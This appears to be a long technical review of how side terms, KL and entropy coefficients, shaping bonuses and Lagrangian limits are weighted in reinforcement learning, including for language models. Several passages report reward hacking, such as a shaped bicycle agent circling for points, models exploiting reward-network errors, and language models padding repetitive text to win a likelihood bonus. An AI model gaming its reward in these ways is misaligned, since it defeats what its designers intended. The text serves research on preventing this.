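The marker requirement was easy to meet because looking at something barely interferes with walking. Agents met it at all seven weights, and several of those weights also gave good navigation. Lava was in the way of the goal, so agents walked through it at low weights and did not navigate well at high weights. The two successful pairs of weights were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0.

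The two studies disagree less than it seems, because they judged success differently. Selder and colleagues mainly counted successful button presses, so any weights that didn't disrupt the task were acceptable. Roy and colleagues also required precise rates for the side behaviours, and a weight that meets one requirement can easily miss another. A designer who needs a particular level of safety or brevity faces the same difficulty as Roy and colleagues.

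The number of runs grows quickly with the number of requirements. With seven values per weight, five requirements would take 16,807 runs. The search over three requirements already used about a billion steps of simulated experience, at 3 million per run. It found no weights that worked, but a finer or smarter search might have. Such weights could also be hard to find because, when requirements limit average rates, the best policy may have to act randomly in some states. This can place it between two corners of the hull, where no weight makes it the unique optimum.

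Roy and colleagues proposed stating the required rates directly and letting the algorithm adjust the weights during training. This worked for each requirement on its own. With five requirements at once, the agent satisfied all of them but failed to reach the goal. They solved this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of attempts, and by letting the weight on the main reward rise while the agent fell short of that rate. Agents then met every requirement and reached the goal after 10 million steps of training.

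### When the weight stays the same and the learner improves

Behaviour can also change abruptly at a fixed weight. Suppose the side term in the first example has a weight of 0.9 and the model has learned the balanced policy, which scores (6, 5) for a total of 10.5. With more training or a larger network, the model becomes able to carry out a fourth policy, which scores (1, 14) for a total of 13.6. The model switches to it, and its main score falls from 6 to 1.

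Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for sharp changes in behaviour in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and in an Atari game. They trained networks of very different sizes on nine flawed rewards, then scored the results with the reward they wanted. In five cases the larger networks scored worse, and in four of these the drop was sudden.

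This work gives only limited evidence about badly chosen weights, although people often cite it for that purpose. Four of the nine flawed rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights, and only one of these, which penalised lane changes too lightly, made larger networks perform worse, with a sudden drop. In the best-known example, a car stops at the end of a slip road so that motorway traffic can flow faster. This happened because the designers had replaced average commuting time with average speed, not because they had chosen a bad weight.

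Still, the count of one in four may be too low. For a separate test of methods for detecting bad policies, one of the researchers labelled policies by their true reward, marking 7 of 10 as problematic for one wrongly weighted traffic reward and 9 of 12 for the other. The main results list only one of these two rewards as harmful. Pan and colleagues also trained an agent in the Atari game on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued, even though making the network larger had done no harm.

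In later work by Li and colleagues, the smallest language models collapsed under the reward for negative answers just as the largest did, which complicates the link with capability.

### The KL and entropy coefficients

Two weights common in language-model training follow a different geometry. A KL penalty with coefficient β changes the goal of training to maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

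where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model. Implementations usually estimate the penalty from each token, as β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook.

The KL penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so unlike a length penalty, it is not an average of fixed scores for individual responses. Its curvature makes the best policy change smoothly with β. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β). If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). The table shows the result for a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time and one that it solves once in a million attempts.

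| β | Reference success of 10% | Reference success of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2% |
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

At a large β, the model stays at its starting point. Success rises smoothly as β falls, but the rise can be steep. On the harder problem, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the best policy's success rate from 2% to nearly 100%. The right β therefore depends on how rare good answers are, which helps explain why some teams consider the penalty too restrictive for difficult reasoning. GRPO also weakens the penalty in practice. It divides the reward's signal by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the signal but leaves the penalty in the loss unchanged. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a β of 0.001 acts like 0.0003.

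Even a very small β changes which policies are optimal. With no penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that gives the same answer in the same words each time. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative frequencies preserved. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the penalty implicitly selecting one of the many optimal policies. This result describes the optimum, and a tiny penalty may be too weak to bring real training anywhere near it.

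Practice has moved towards small coefficients or none. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites two 2025 papers that advocate dropping the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Liu and colleagues kept it, with a coefficient of 0.001 for tool calling and 0.0005 for mathematics and code.

The evidence for keeping the penalty comes mostly from rewards that are easier to exploit than a check of the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends it when a neural network supplies the reward, since a policy that maximises such a reward alone may exploit the network's errors. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared coefficients of 0 and 0.005 for models rewarded for their own certainty, and the penalty moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026),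 which covers tasks without checkable answers, a larger coefficient helped stop the written reasoning from shrinking to almost nothing. But Li and colleagues' experiments showed that the penalty does not always prevent takeover.

The KL penalty has two parts, which need each other. Written out,

−β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·H(π) + β·E[log π_ref(y|x)]

where H is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The penalty therefore equals an entropy bonus plus a reward for text that the reference model finds likely. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) shows what can happen with a version of the second part alone. The researchers added a bonus for the average likelihood of a response's tokens under the reference model, which only responses that passed at least some of the checks could earn. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but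 a rating of response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, since repeated text is easy to predict. The share of distinct two-token sequences was 0.177, compared with 0.713 before training.

An entropy bonus on its own rewards all unlikely tokens equally, including nonsense. Suppose a model chooses one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and only one choice earns a reward of 1. With an entropy coefficient of 0.05, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus picks the right token 99.98% of the time. This falls to 18% at a coefficient of 0.1 and 0.15% at 0.2. The change is smooth, but doubling the coefficient twice takes the best policy from almost always right to nearly random. A coefficient of 0.2 would do little harm for a robot choosing between two actions, where the best policy would still be right 99.3% of the time.

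## Can a side term help learning without changing the goal?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An agent that can barely stay upright has little chance of finding the goal by accident, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal. At first they did not penalise riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned the reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back.

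The reward for progress was meant only to guide the agent until it could reach the goal. A designer can keep such a reward from changing the goal by making the penalty for losing progress exactly equal to the reward for gaining it.

### A bonus that cancels around every loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form of a harmless hint. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

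F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, without discounting. Each step forwards or backwards loses 1 point, and the last move, from the fourth position to the goal, earns 100. A plain progress bonus adds 3 points to each forward step before the last move. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, and 9 for the goal, add the same 3 points to those steps but subtract 3 for each step back. The table compares three routes, where a detour is one step forward and one step back.

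| Route from the first position | No bonus | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 1,000 detours, never arriving | −2,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |

Every detour earns the agent a point under the plain bonus, so it scores highest by making as many as it can. The agent loses 2 points per detour with the potential-based bonus, the same as with no bonus.

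The same cancellation happens on any path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If all attempts end in a state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot change where it started.

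Now let Q(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. With the bonus, it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the equation holds for every policy, not just the best one. A policy that scores 2 points below the best without the bonus therefore also scores 2 points below the best with it.

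Small mistakes in the formula reopen the loophole. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designer leaves it out of the bonus. A detour then earns 3 points now and loses 3 points one step later, which discounting reduces to 2.97, so the agent gains 0.03 per detour. In the four-position example, an agent that is at the fourth position when time runs out also keeps 9 points of bonus without arriving, unless the designer gives every ending the same potential.

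Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some tasks, so a designer who wants to use one needs to know more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

### What the guarantee leaves out

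The theorem is about which policy is best, but the choice of potential can still greatly affect how soon training finds that policy. The ideal potential is V*(s), the return that the best policy would get from each state. Subtracting it from the Q-values leaves 0 for the best action in each state and a negative number for every worse one, so the agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows V* before solving the task, but an estimate may be good enough. In one of the test tasks from 1999, an agent crossed a grid, losing 1 point per step, and each move went the intended way with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. The estimate used as the potential was minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a 10-by-10 grid, the corner opposite the goal is 18 moves away, so its potential is −22.5.

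Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, in algorithms that learn Q-values, a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. A good potential therefore gives the learner a head start, while a poor one gives it wrong initial estimates that training has to correct.

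Potential-based shaping may not speed up learning at all for policy-gradient methods, which include most of those used for language models. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved that it does not change the average update in these methods. From step t onwards, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s_t), the negative of the current state's potential. This sum is the same whichever action the agent takes at that step, so its effect on the policy gradient averages out to zero. The shaping can still make individual updates more or less noisy. For example, in a one-step task where no action earns more than 1 point, any potential above 2 makes them noisier.

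If GRPO gives each response a single total score, the bonus cancels out. The token bonuses sum to minus the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every response in the group, so subtracting the group's mean score removes it.

On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but were much less sensitive to scaling and so easier to tune. The theorem may explain this, because multiplying a potential by ten gives another potential. A badly chosen scale can therefore slow training but cannot change which policy is best.

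Potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, which is also their main restriction. A robot arm that swings in a circle and returns to the same state has used energy, but its bonuses cancel out. If the main objective doesn't include energy use, these bonuses cannot make the robot economical. Designers who want economy, smooth movement or brevity for its own sake need a term that changes the goal, and the difficulty is adding it without preventing the agent from learning the task.

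### Task first, behaviour later

One answer is to add the term late. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, split a robot's reward into a base part, which measures or guides the task, and an auxiliary part for the desired behaviour:

r = (1 − w)·r_base + w·r_aux

Training has two stages.

1. The weight w is 0, and the robot learns the task alone.
2. When progress on the task levels off, w rises steadily to its final value over 200,000 steps and stays there.

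The algorithm decides when to switch by fitting a line to the recent base rewards. It switches once the slope has stayed close to zero and the robot scores at least 1.5 times what random actions would. It stores the two parts of the reward separately, so it can rescore old experience with the current weight. This requires a learning method that can reuse old data, and Freitag and colleagues used two standard ones, SAC and TD3.

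The experiments included 12 tasks from DeepMind's Control Suite with a penalty for large actions, and four robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill3 simulator with penalties for effort, jerky motion and abrupt commands. In the last test, a mobile robot had to reach a goal among obstacles while keeping to a set speed and a planned path. The baselines were SAC and TD3 trained on the full reward from the beginning. The table averages results from the two algorithms, each with three runs per setting.

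| Tasks and final weight | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, 0.5 | Base reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Control Suite, 0.5 | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| Arm tasks, 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, average of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

The two-stage robots did much better at the tasks and somewhat better on the full reward, but their actions were a little less economical. On the Control Suite, where the two parts of the reward count equally, the averages imply that the score for small actions fell from about 0.86 to 0.79.

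The clearest gain was in finger-spin, where a robotic finger has to spin an object. SAC scored 0.44 on the full reward when it trained on that reward throughout, and 0.83 when it trained in two stages. The single-stage baseline did not learn the task at all and had probably learned to keep still. The reported scores imply that the effort term is about 1 when the finger doesn't move (though the printed formula never rises above 0), so a motionless finger would score about 0.5. The effort term had kept the baseline from finding a much better policy under the same reward.

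A curriculum can fix only this kind of failure. The second stage trains on the full reward, so if keeping still is the best policy under that reward, as it was for the robot whose energy penalties outweighed the goal, further training tends to undo what the robot learned in the first stage. On the arm tasks, both the two-stage versions and the baselines ended with success rates near 0% at a weight of 0.75. It is unclear whether keeping still had become the best policy at that weight or the robots lost the skill during training. Scoring a successful robot from the first stage with the full reward would help settle this.

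The mobile robot experiment had this problem. In an early version, the 10 points for reaching the goal were part of the base reward, so the second stage reduced them. With SAC, a policy then scored better by ignoring the goal and collecting only the behaviour terms. Freitag and colleagues took the goal reward out of the weighting and always gave it in full. Even so, at a weight of 0.5 the behaviour terms can give up to 0.75 points per step, so about 13 steps of perfect driving earn as much as reaching the goal, and an attempt can last 300 steps. Unsurprisingly, ordinary TD3 drove more gently than two-stage TD3, took slightly longer per trip and earned a higher average reward, although two-stage TD3 reached the goal at least as often.

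The two-stage versions also had smaller failures. On an easy task in which the finger turns an object, both scored 0.06 to 0.07 points below their baselines on the full reward. On a swimming task, two-stage TD3 fell from 0.51 to 0.38.

The exact timing mattered little. Switching after 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps worked about as well as the automatic rule, and switching after 250,000 was worse but still beat the baseline. Introducing the behaviour terms all at once gave nearly the same result as phasing them in. Fixed performance thresholds were less reliable. On the swimming task the robot never reached them, so it stayed in the first stage and the effort penalty never took effect.

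Freitag and colleagues also cite an earlier three-stage curriculum for driving autonomous trucks that one of them helped develop, which proved largely ineffective. Three runs per setting on simulated robots are not enough to show which tasks will benefit, but their explanation is reasonable: the method helps most when the robot can learn the task and the behaviour terms discourage the exploration needed to learn it.

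Hints should follow the opposite schedule, strong at first and weaker later. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) describes a teacher program that adjusts auxiliary rewards as a robot's abilities change, while the task objective stays fixed. If a schedule removes a hint completely, training ends on the main objective alone, so the hint can affect the final policy only by changing where that last stage of training starts.

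### Learning how far to trust a hint

A schedule assumes that the designer's hint is worth following at some point. Gupta and colleagues developed a method that can discover that it is not. BARFI, short for behaviour alignment reward function's implicit optimization, trains on a learned mixture of rewards:

r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s)·r_main(s, a) + φ₃(s)·r_hint(s, a)

The multipliers φ₂ and φ₃ can differ from state to state, and φ₁ is an extra reward that the algorithm learns. An inner loop trains a policy on this mixture, and an outer loop adjusts the mixture so that the resulting policy scores better on the main reward alone. If a hint makes the policy score worse on the main reward, the outer loop can set the hint's multiplier to zero or a negative value.

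The outer loop could often do just as well by ignoring every hint, since the main reward already defines the best policy. The method therefore also learns its own discount factor and favours low values. A policy that looks only a few steps ahead can do well only if the mixed reward gives prompt and accurate feedback, which a good hint can provide.

In a small grid, Gupta and colleagues gave 100 points for reaching the goal and 50 for each entry to the central square. This recreates the bicycle problem, because an agent can keep returning to the centre for more points. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre, and the agent reached the goal.

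They also tested hints that rewarded the agent for copying a particular policy. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole, and the maximum score is 500. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and a score near 1 means the car reaches the top.

| Task and hint | BARFI | Plain sum | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, copy a good policy | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
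| CartPole, copy a bad policy | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar, copy a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, go fast | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases. It scored slightly below the plain sum with the good hint on CartPole, a small loss in exchange for protection against the bad hint.

With potential-based shaping on CartPole, the good hint ruined learning and the bad one led to a perfect score. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which makes the bonus slightly negative when the agent follows a good hint twice in a row. A more direct explanation is that these hints depend on the action. The bonuses from step t onwards telescope to −Φ(s_t, a_t), so the agent loses exactly the hint's value whenever it takes the recommended action. The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, so the CartPole results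 show the effect of breaking that condition. The failure with the speed hint on MountainCar may be better evidence against potentials, since speed is part of the car's state. But a valid potential leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, so a car that never reaches the top would learn nothing from it on average.

BARFI's flexibility is expensive. To improve the mixture, the outer loop has to know how the finished policy would change if the reward changed slightly. At the end of inner training the update Δ is zero, and differentiating that condition gives

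dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹·A

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, H measures how Δ changes with θ, and A measures how Δ changes with φ. For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. BARFI approximates the product with a short series and never stores H, which keeps time and memory proportional to the number of parameters. The formula assumes that inner training has finished, but in practice the algorithm stops it after a set number of updates.

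Gupta and colleagues' largest test was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns points for moving forward and loses points for the torque at its joints. With the normal torque penalty, all the methods appeared to learn. When the penalty was four times as large, only the two versions of BARFI made progress on average over 15 trials.

Whether this counts as a success depends on why the designer included the cost. The outer loop selects policies only by forward movement, so it can discard the torque cost whenever the cost reduces that movement. If the cost was there to save energy or protect the motors, a policy that runs fast without limiting torque means the side term has been ignored.

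### Exploration bonuses that distract from the task

Exploration bonuses are a looser kind of hint because they do not indicate where the goal is. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) studied these bonuses in Atari games, mainly using random network distillation. In this method, the agent learns to predict the output of a fixed random network and earns a bonus where its predictions are poor, which suggests that it has rarely seen similar states.

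Adding the novelty bonus to the game score worked much better than training on the score alone in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, but much worse in James Bond. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small maze where every location is new at first. The agent can follow a corridor full of novelty bonuses and miss the real rewards, which are easy to find in another part of the maze. The best weight for the bonus differs from game to game and may also change during training, as the agent moves from finding points to collecting them efficiently.

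Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from a requirement: a policy trained with the bonus must earn as many game points as the best policy trained without it. The bonus can then decide only between policies that are equally good at the game. Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on game points alone and uses it as the standard. The policy with the bonus maximises

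(1 + α)·(game points) + (novelty bonus)

where α is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts to enforce the requirement. After each stage of training the mixed policy, EIPO updates it:

α ← α − β·(J_mixed − J_task)

J_mixed and J_task are the average game points of the two policies, and β is a step size. If the mixed policy scores lower, α rises and the bonus counts for less. At α = 4, the bonus has a fifth of the influence it has at α = 0. If neither policy has scored any points, the difference is zero and α doesn't change, so the bonus keeps driving exploration, which a game like Montezuma's Revenge requires.

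Running two policies would normally double the amount of play needed. EIPO avoids this by having them take turns. One plays, and the other learns from the recorded games, with a limit on how far its behaviour can move from that of the policy that played. Switching at every update hurt performance, so each turn lasts until the objective stops improving. The two policies also share the part of the network that processes images. This saves memory, but training one policy can damage the other, so EIPO adds a training objective to guard against this.

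EIPO matched the better of the two simpler methods in both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games, and in some of them EIPO beat strong baselines with and without the bonus. But the comparison policy is only the best that training has found so far. If that policy is mediocre, the bonus may still be distracting an agent that matches it.

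### What each method requires

The methods differ in what they ask of the designer and in how much a side term can affect the final behaviour.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What training needs | Effect of the side term on the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | A potential for every state | Only the extra bonus | None |
| Two-stage curriculum | A split between task and behaviour terms, and a final weight | A rule for switching and reusable experience | The same as in the full reward |
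| BARFI | A main reward that can be trusted, and a hint | An outer loop around training | None intended, since only the main reward counts |
| EIPO | A main reward that can be trusted, and a bonus | A second policy and an adjustable multiplier | Decides between policies that are equally good at the task |

A potential is easy to write for the bicycle because distance from the goal is a good measure of progress. Judging how close a half-written proof or program is to being correct is much harder. BARFI and EIPO do not require that judgment, but both use the main reward to detect when a side term is doing harm, so neither can protect a quality that the main reward fails to measure.

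Of the four methods, only the two-stage curriculum is designed for behaviour that the designer wants to keep even if it lowers task performance, and the designer still has to choose a final weight. Freitag and colleagues considered setting limits instead, as in much research on safe reinforcement learning. They decided against it because energy use and smoothness have no natural cut-off, and a robot should keep improving on both even after meeting a limit.

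## Does replacing the weight with a limit solve the problem?

Suppose a delivery robot may spend at most 25 seconds per trip in restricted areas. No formula converts that limit into a penalty weight, so a designer who uses a weighted sum has to try weights until the robot's time there is about right. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set the limit directly, as a constraint threshold, and adjusts the weight during training to make the robot meet it. The designer no longer has to guess the weight, but the weight can oscillate during training, and the limit may be impossible to meet.

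### A limit and a moving weight

The formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs to the usual rewards and gives each cost a limit d. With one cost, the goal is to

maximise J_main(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

where J_main is the average return on the main objective and J_cost is the average total cost per attempt. Because the limit applies to an average, a robot that spends 50 seconds in restricted areas on half its trips and none on the rest still meets it. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, put the chance of exceeding such a limit at very roughly 50%, and set a limit on the probability of an unsafe attempt instead. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*,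 go further and require safety in every state, with a neural network that sets a separate penalty for each one.

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to combine the return and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_main(π) − λ·(J_cost(π) − d)

Here λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. Training maximizes L over policies and minimizes it over λ. If a policy's cost is above the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the cost is below the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the main return.

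For any fixed λ, the product λ·d is the same for every policy, so the policy simply trains on the main reward minus λ times the cost. This is an ordinary composite reward with λ as the weight. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_cost − d), and moving λ against that slope gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_cost − d))

where η is a step size. The table runs this update with a limit of 25, a step size of 0.02 and made-up costs.

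| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 40 | +15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 34 | +9 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 27 | +2 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 15 | −10 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 19 | −6 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 28 | +3 | 0.46 |

The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the penalty is stronger than it needs to be, so the cost drops well below 25. The multiplier then falls too far, and the cost climbs back over the limit.

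If the cost stays at 40 whatever the robot tries, λ rises by 0.3 at every update and reaches 30 after 100 updates. Each second in a restricted area then offsets 30 points of main reward. If no policy can bring the cost down to 30, λ keeps growing, and the limit itself causes the side term to dominate until the main objective has practically no influence.

If the cost settles at 20 instead, λ falls by 0.1 per update from its peak of 0.82 and reaches zero on the ninth update. The robot then trains on the main reward alone. This is harmless if good routes avoid the restricted areas anyway. If they don't, the cost eventually passes 25 and λ starts to rise again.

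The multiplier can rise much faster than it falls. Peng and colleagues consider a requirement that 99.9% of attempts be safe. With a step size of 1, a policy that is safe half the time raises the multiplier by 0.499 per update, but a perfectly safe policy lowers it by only 0.001. Undoing one such increase therefore takes 499 perfectly safe updates, during which the policy is far too cautious. To prevent this, they slow or stop the multiplier's accumulation while the violation is large.

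### What the duality theorem guarantees

Whether the right multiplier always exists depends on the duality gap. Each λ has a highest value of L that any policy can reach. The gap is the lowest of these values over all λ, minus the best main return within the limit, and it is never negative. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare.

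The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The main return and the cost are both sums weighted by these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs, so its return and cost are also the averages of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph.

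The three policies from the earlier discussion of weights show what the theorem leaves open. Their main and side scores are (10, 0) for thorough answers, (4, 5) for balanced ones and (0, 10) for terse ones, and the designer now requires a side score of at least 5. The Lagrangian is the main score plus λ·(side score − 5):

- **Thorough:** 10 − 5λ
- **Balanced:** 4
- **Terse:** 5λ

The highest of these is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 5. If the model must always use one of the three policies, the best one within the limit is the balanced policy, with a main score of 4, so the gap is 1. If it can give thorough and terse answers equally often, it scores (5, 5) and the gap is zero. The theorem holds because it allows such mixtures.

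Setting λ to 1 does not guarantee the mixture, however, because both extremes have the same L as the mixture at that weight. Suppose the learner always switches to the policy with the highest L, and the step size is again 0.02. At λ = 0.95 it gives thorough answers, which fall 5 short of the required side score, so λ rises to 1.05. It then gives terse answers, which exceed the requirement by 5, so λ returns to 0.95 and the cycle repeats forever. The average over training is exactly (5, 5), but a designer who keeps the final model gets one of the extremes.

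Paternain and colleagues also proved that repeated multiplier updates converge, but their proof covers the value of L, not the policy. For example, at λ = 0.95 the highest L is 5.25, close to the correct value of 5, but the policy that achieves it has a side score of 0. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this by giving the policy the current multipliers as an extra input. The multipliers keep changing while the policy is in use, so the policy switches between behaviours and meets the limits through that switching.

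The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent any policy and find a nearly optimal one for each λ. If a neural network can match every policy to within an error ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. But Paternain and colleagues point out that many networks for continuous actions output only a mean and perhaps a variance. Such a network cannot represent an even choice between swerving left and swerving right.

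In their test, an agent on a grid could reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer route over a safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact planner found the best route for each multiplier, the gap practically vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly and only approached zero, though the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. With the coarsest description of the grid, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

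The guarantee can also fail when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the policy is judged by its worst case over a range of possible environments. The gap in this example is nonzero unless the range shrinks to a single environment.

### Damping the swings

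Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compared the multiplier update to a thermostat-like controller that reacts only to the accumulated error. Engineers call this integral control and know that it tends to overshoot. The standard improvement is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative part:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

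- Δ is the current cost minus the limit.
- I is the running sum of these differences, never allowed below zero.
- ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell.

Each K value sets the strength of one part. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula is essentially the ordinary update. With K_I = 0.02 and K_P = 0.03, the costs in the earlier table would give a multiplier of 0.75 instead of 0.30 after the first update, and 0.57 instead of 0.72 after the fifth. The penalty takes effect sooner and weakens as soon as the cost drops below the limit.

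Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots earn rewards for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. With the ordinary update, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. Raising K_I alone removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional part removed most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high over a wide range of K_I. The derivative part prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

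Damping can help even with the thorough and terse policies, provided the model shifts gradually between them and can choose between them at random. In the idealised case of very small steps, the ordinary update makes the model circle around the even mixture without settling, and adding a proportional part to that update makes it settle there.

A multiplier also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplies the main reward by 10, the best policy within the limit stays the same, but the multiplier has to become ten times as large, which takes longer. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's gradient to the same size as the reward's. Training then looked nearly identical whether they multiplied the reward by 0.1, 1 or 10.

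PID control still has three strengths to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PID control with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC).

1. The limit tightens gradually. It starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d. If the cost starts level at 40, d is 25 and the speed setting is 0.1, the temporary limit is about 31 after 20 units of time and 25.6 after 50.
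2. An estimator tracks how the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or changes in the policy, and the update compensates for that drift.

PID control is a special case of this method. The table shows how often training exceeded the limit in two simulated driving tasks. PPO, TRPO and DDPG are standard learning algorithms, and GRPO is a variant of PPO.

| Task and algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
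|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, but the gain with DDPG was small. Even the best of these runs was over the limit for a third of training. Much of the improvement seems to come from the gradual tightening. In a separate test with PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 33% for the full method, 65% without the tightening, and 79% for PID. A PID controller with the same gradual limit would have been a useful comparison.

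### No consistent winner

These tests compare one moving multiplier with another. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared moving multipliers with a well-chosen fixed one. They used eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in which a robot moves forward under a speed limit. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, picked the one whose average cost came closest to the desired limit, and compared it with the ordinary update and with PID at two limits per task. They ran every setting ten times, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

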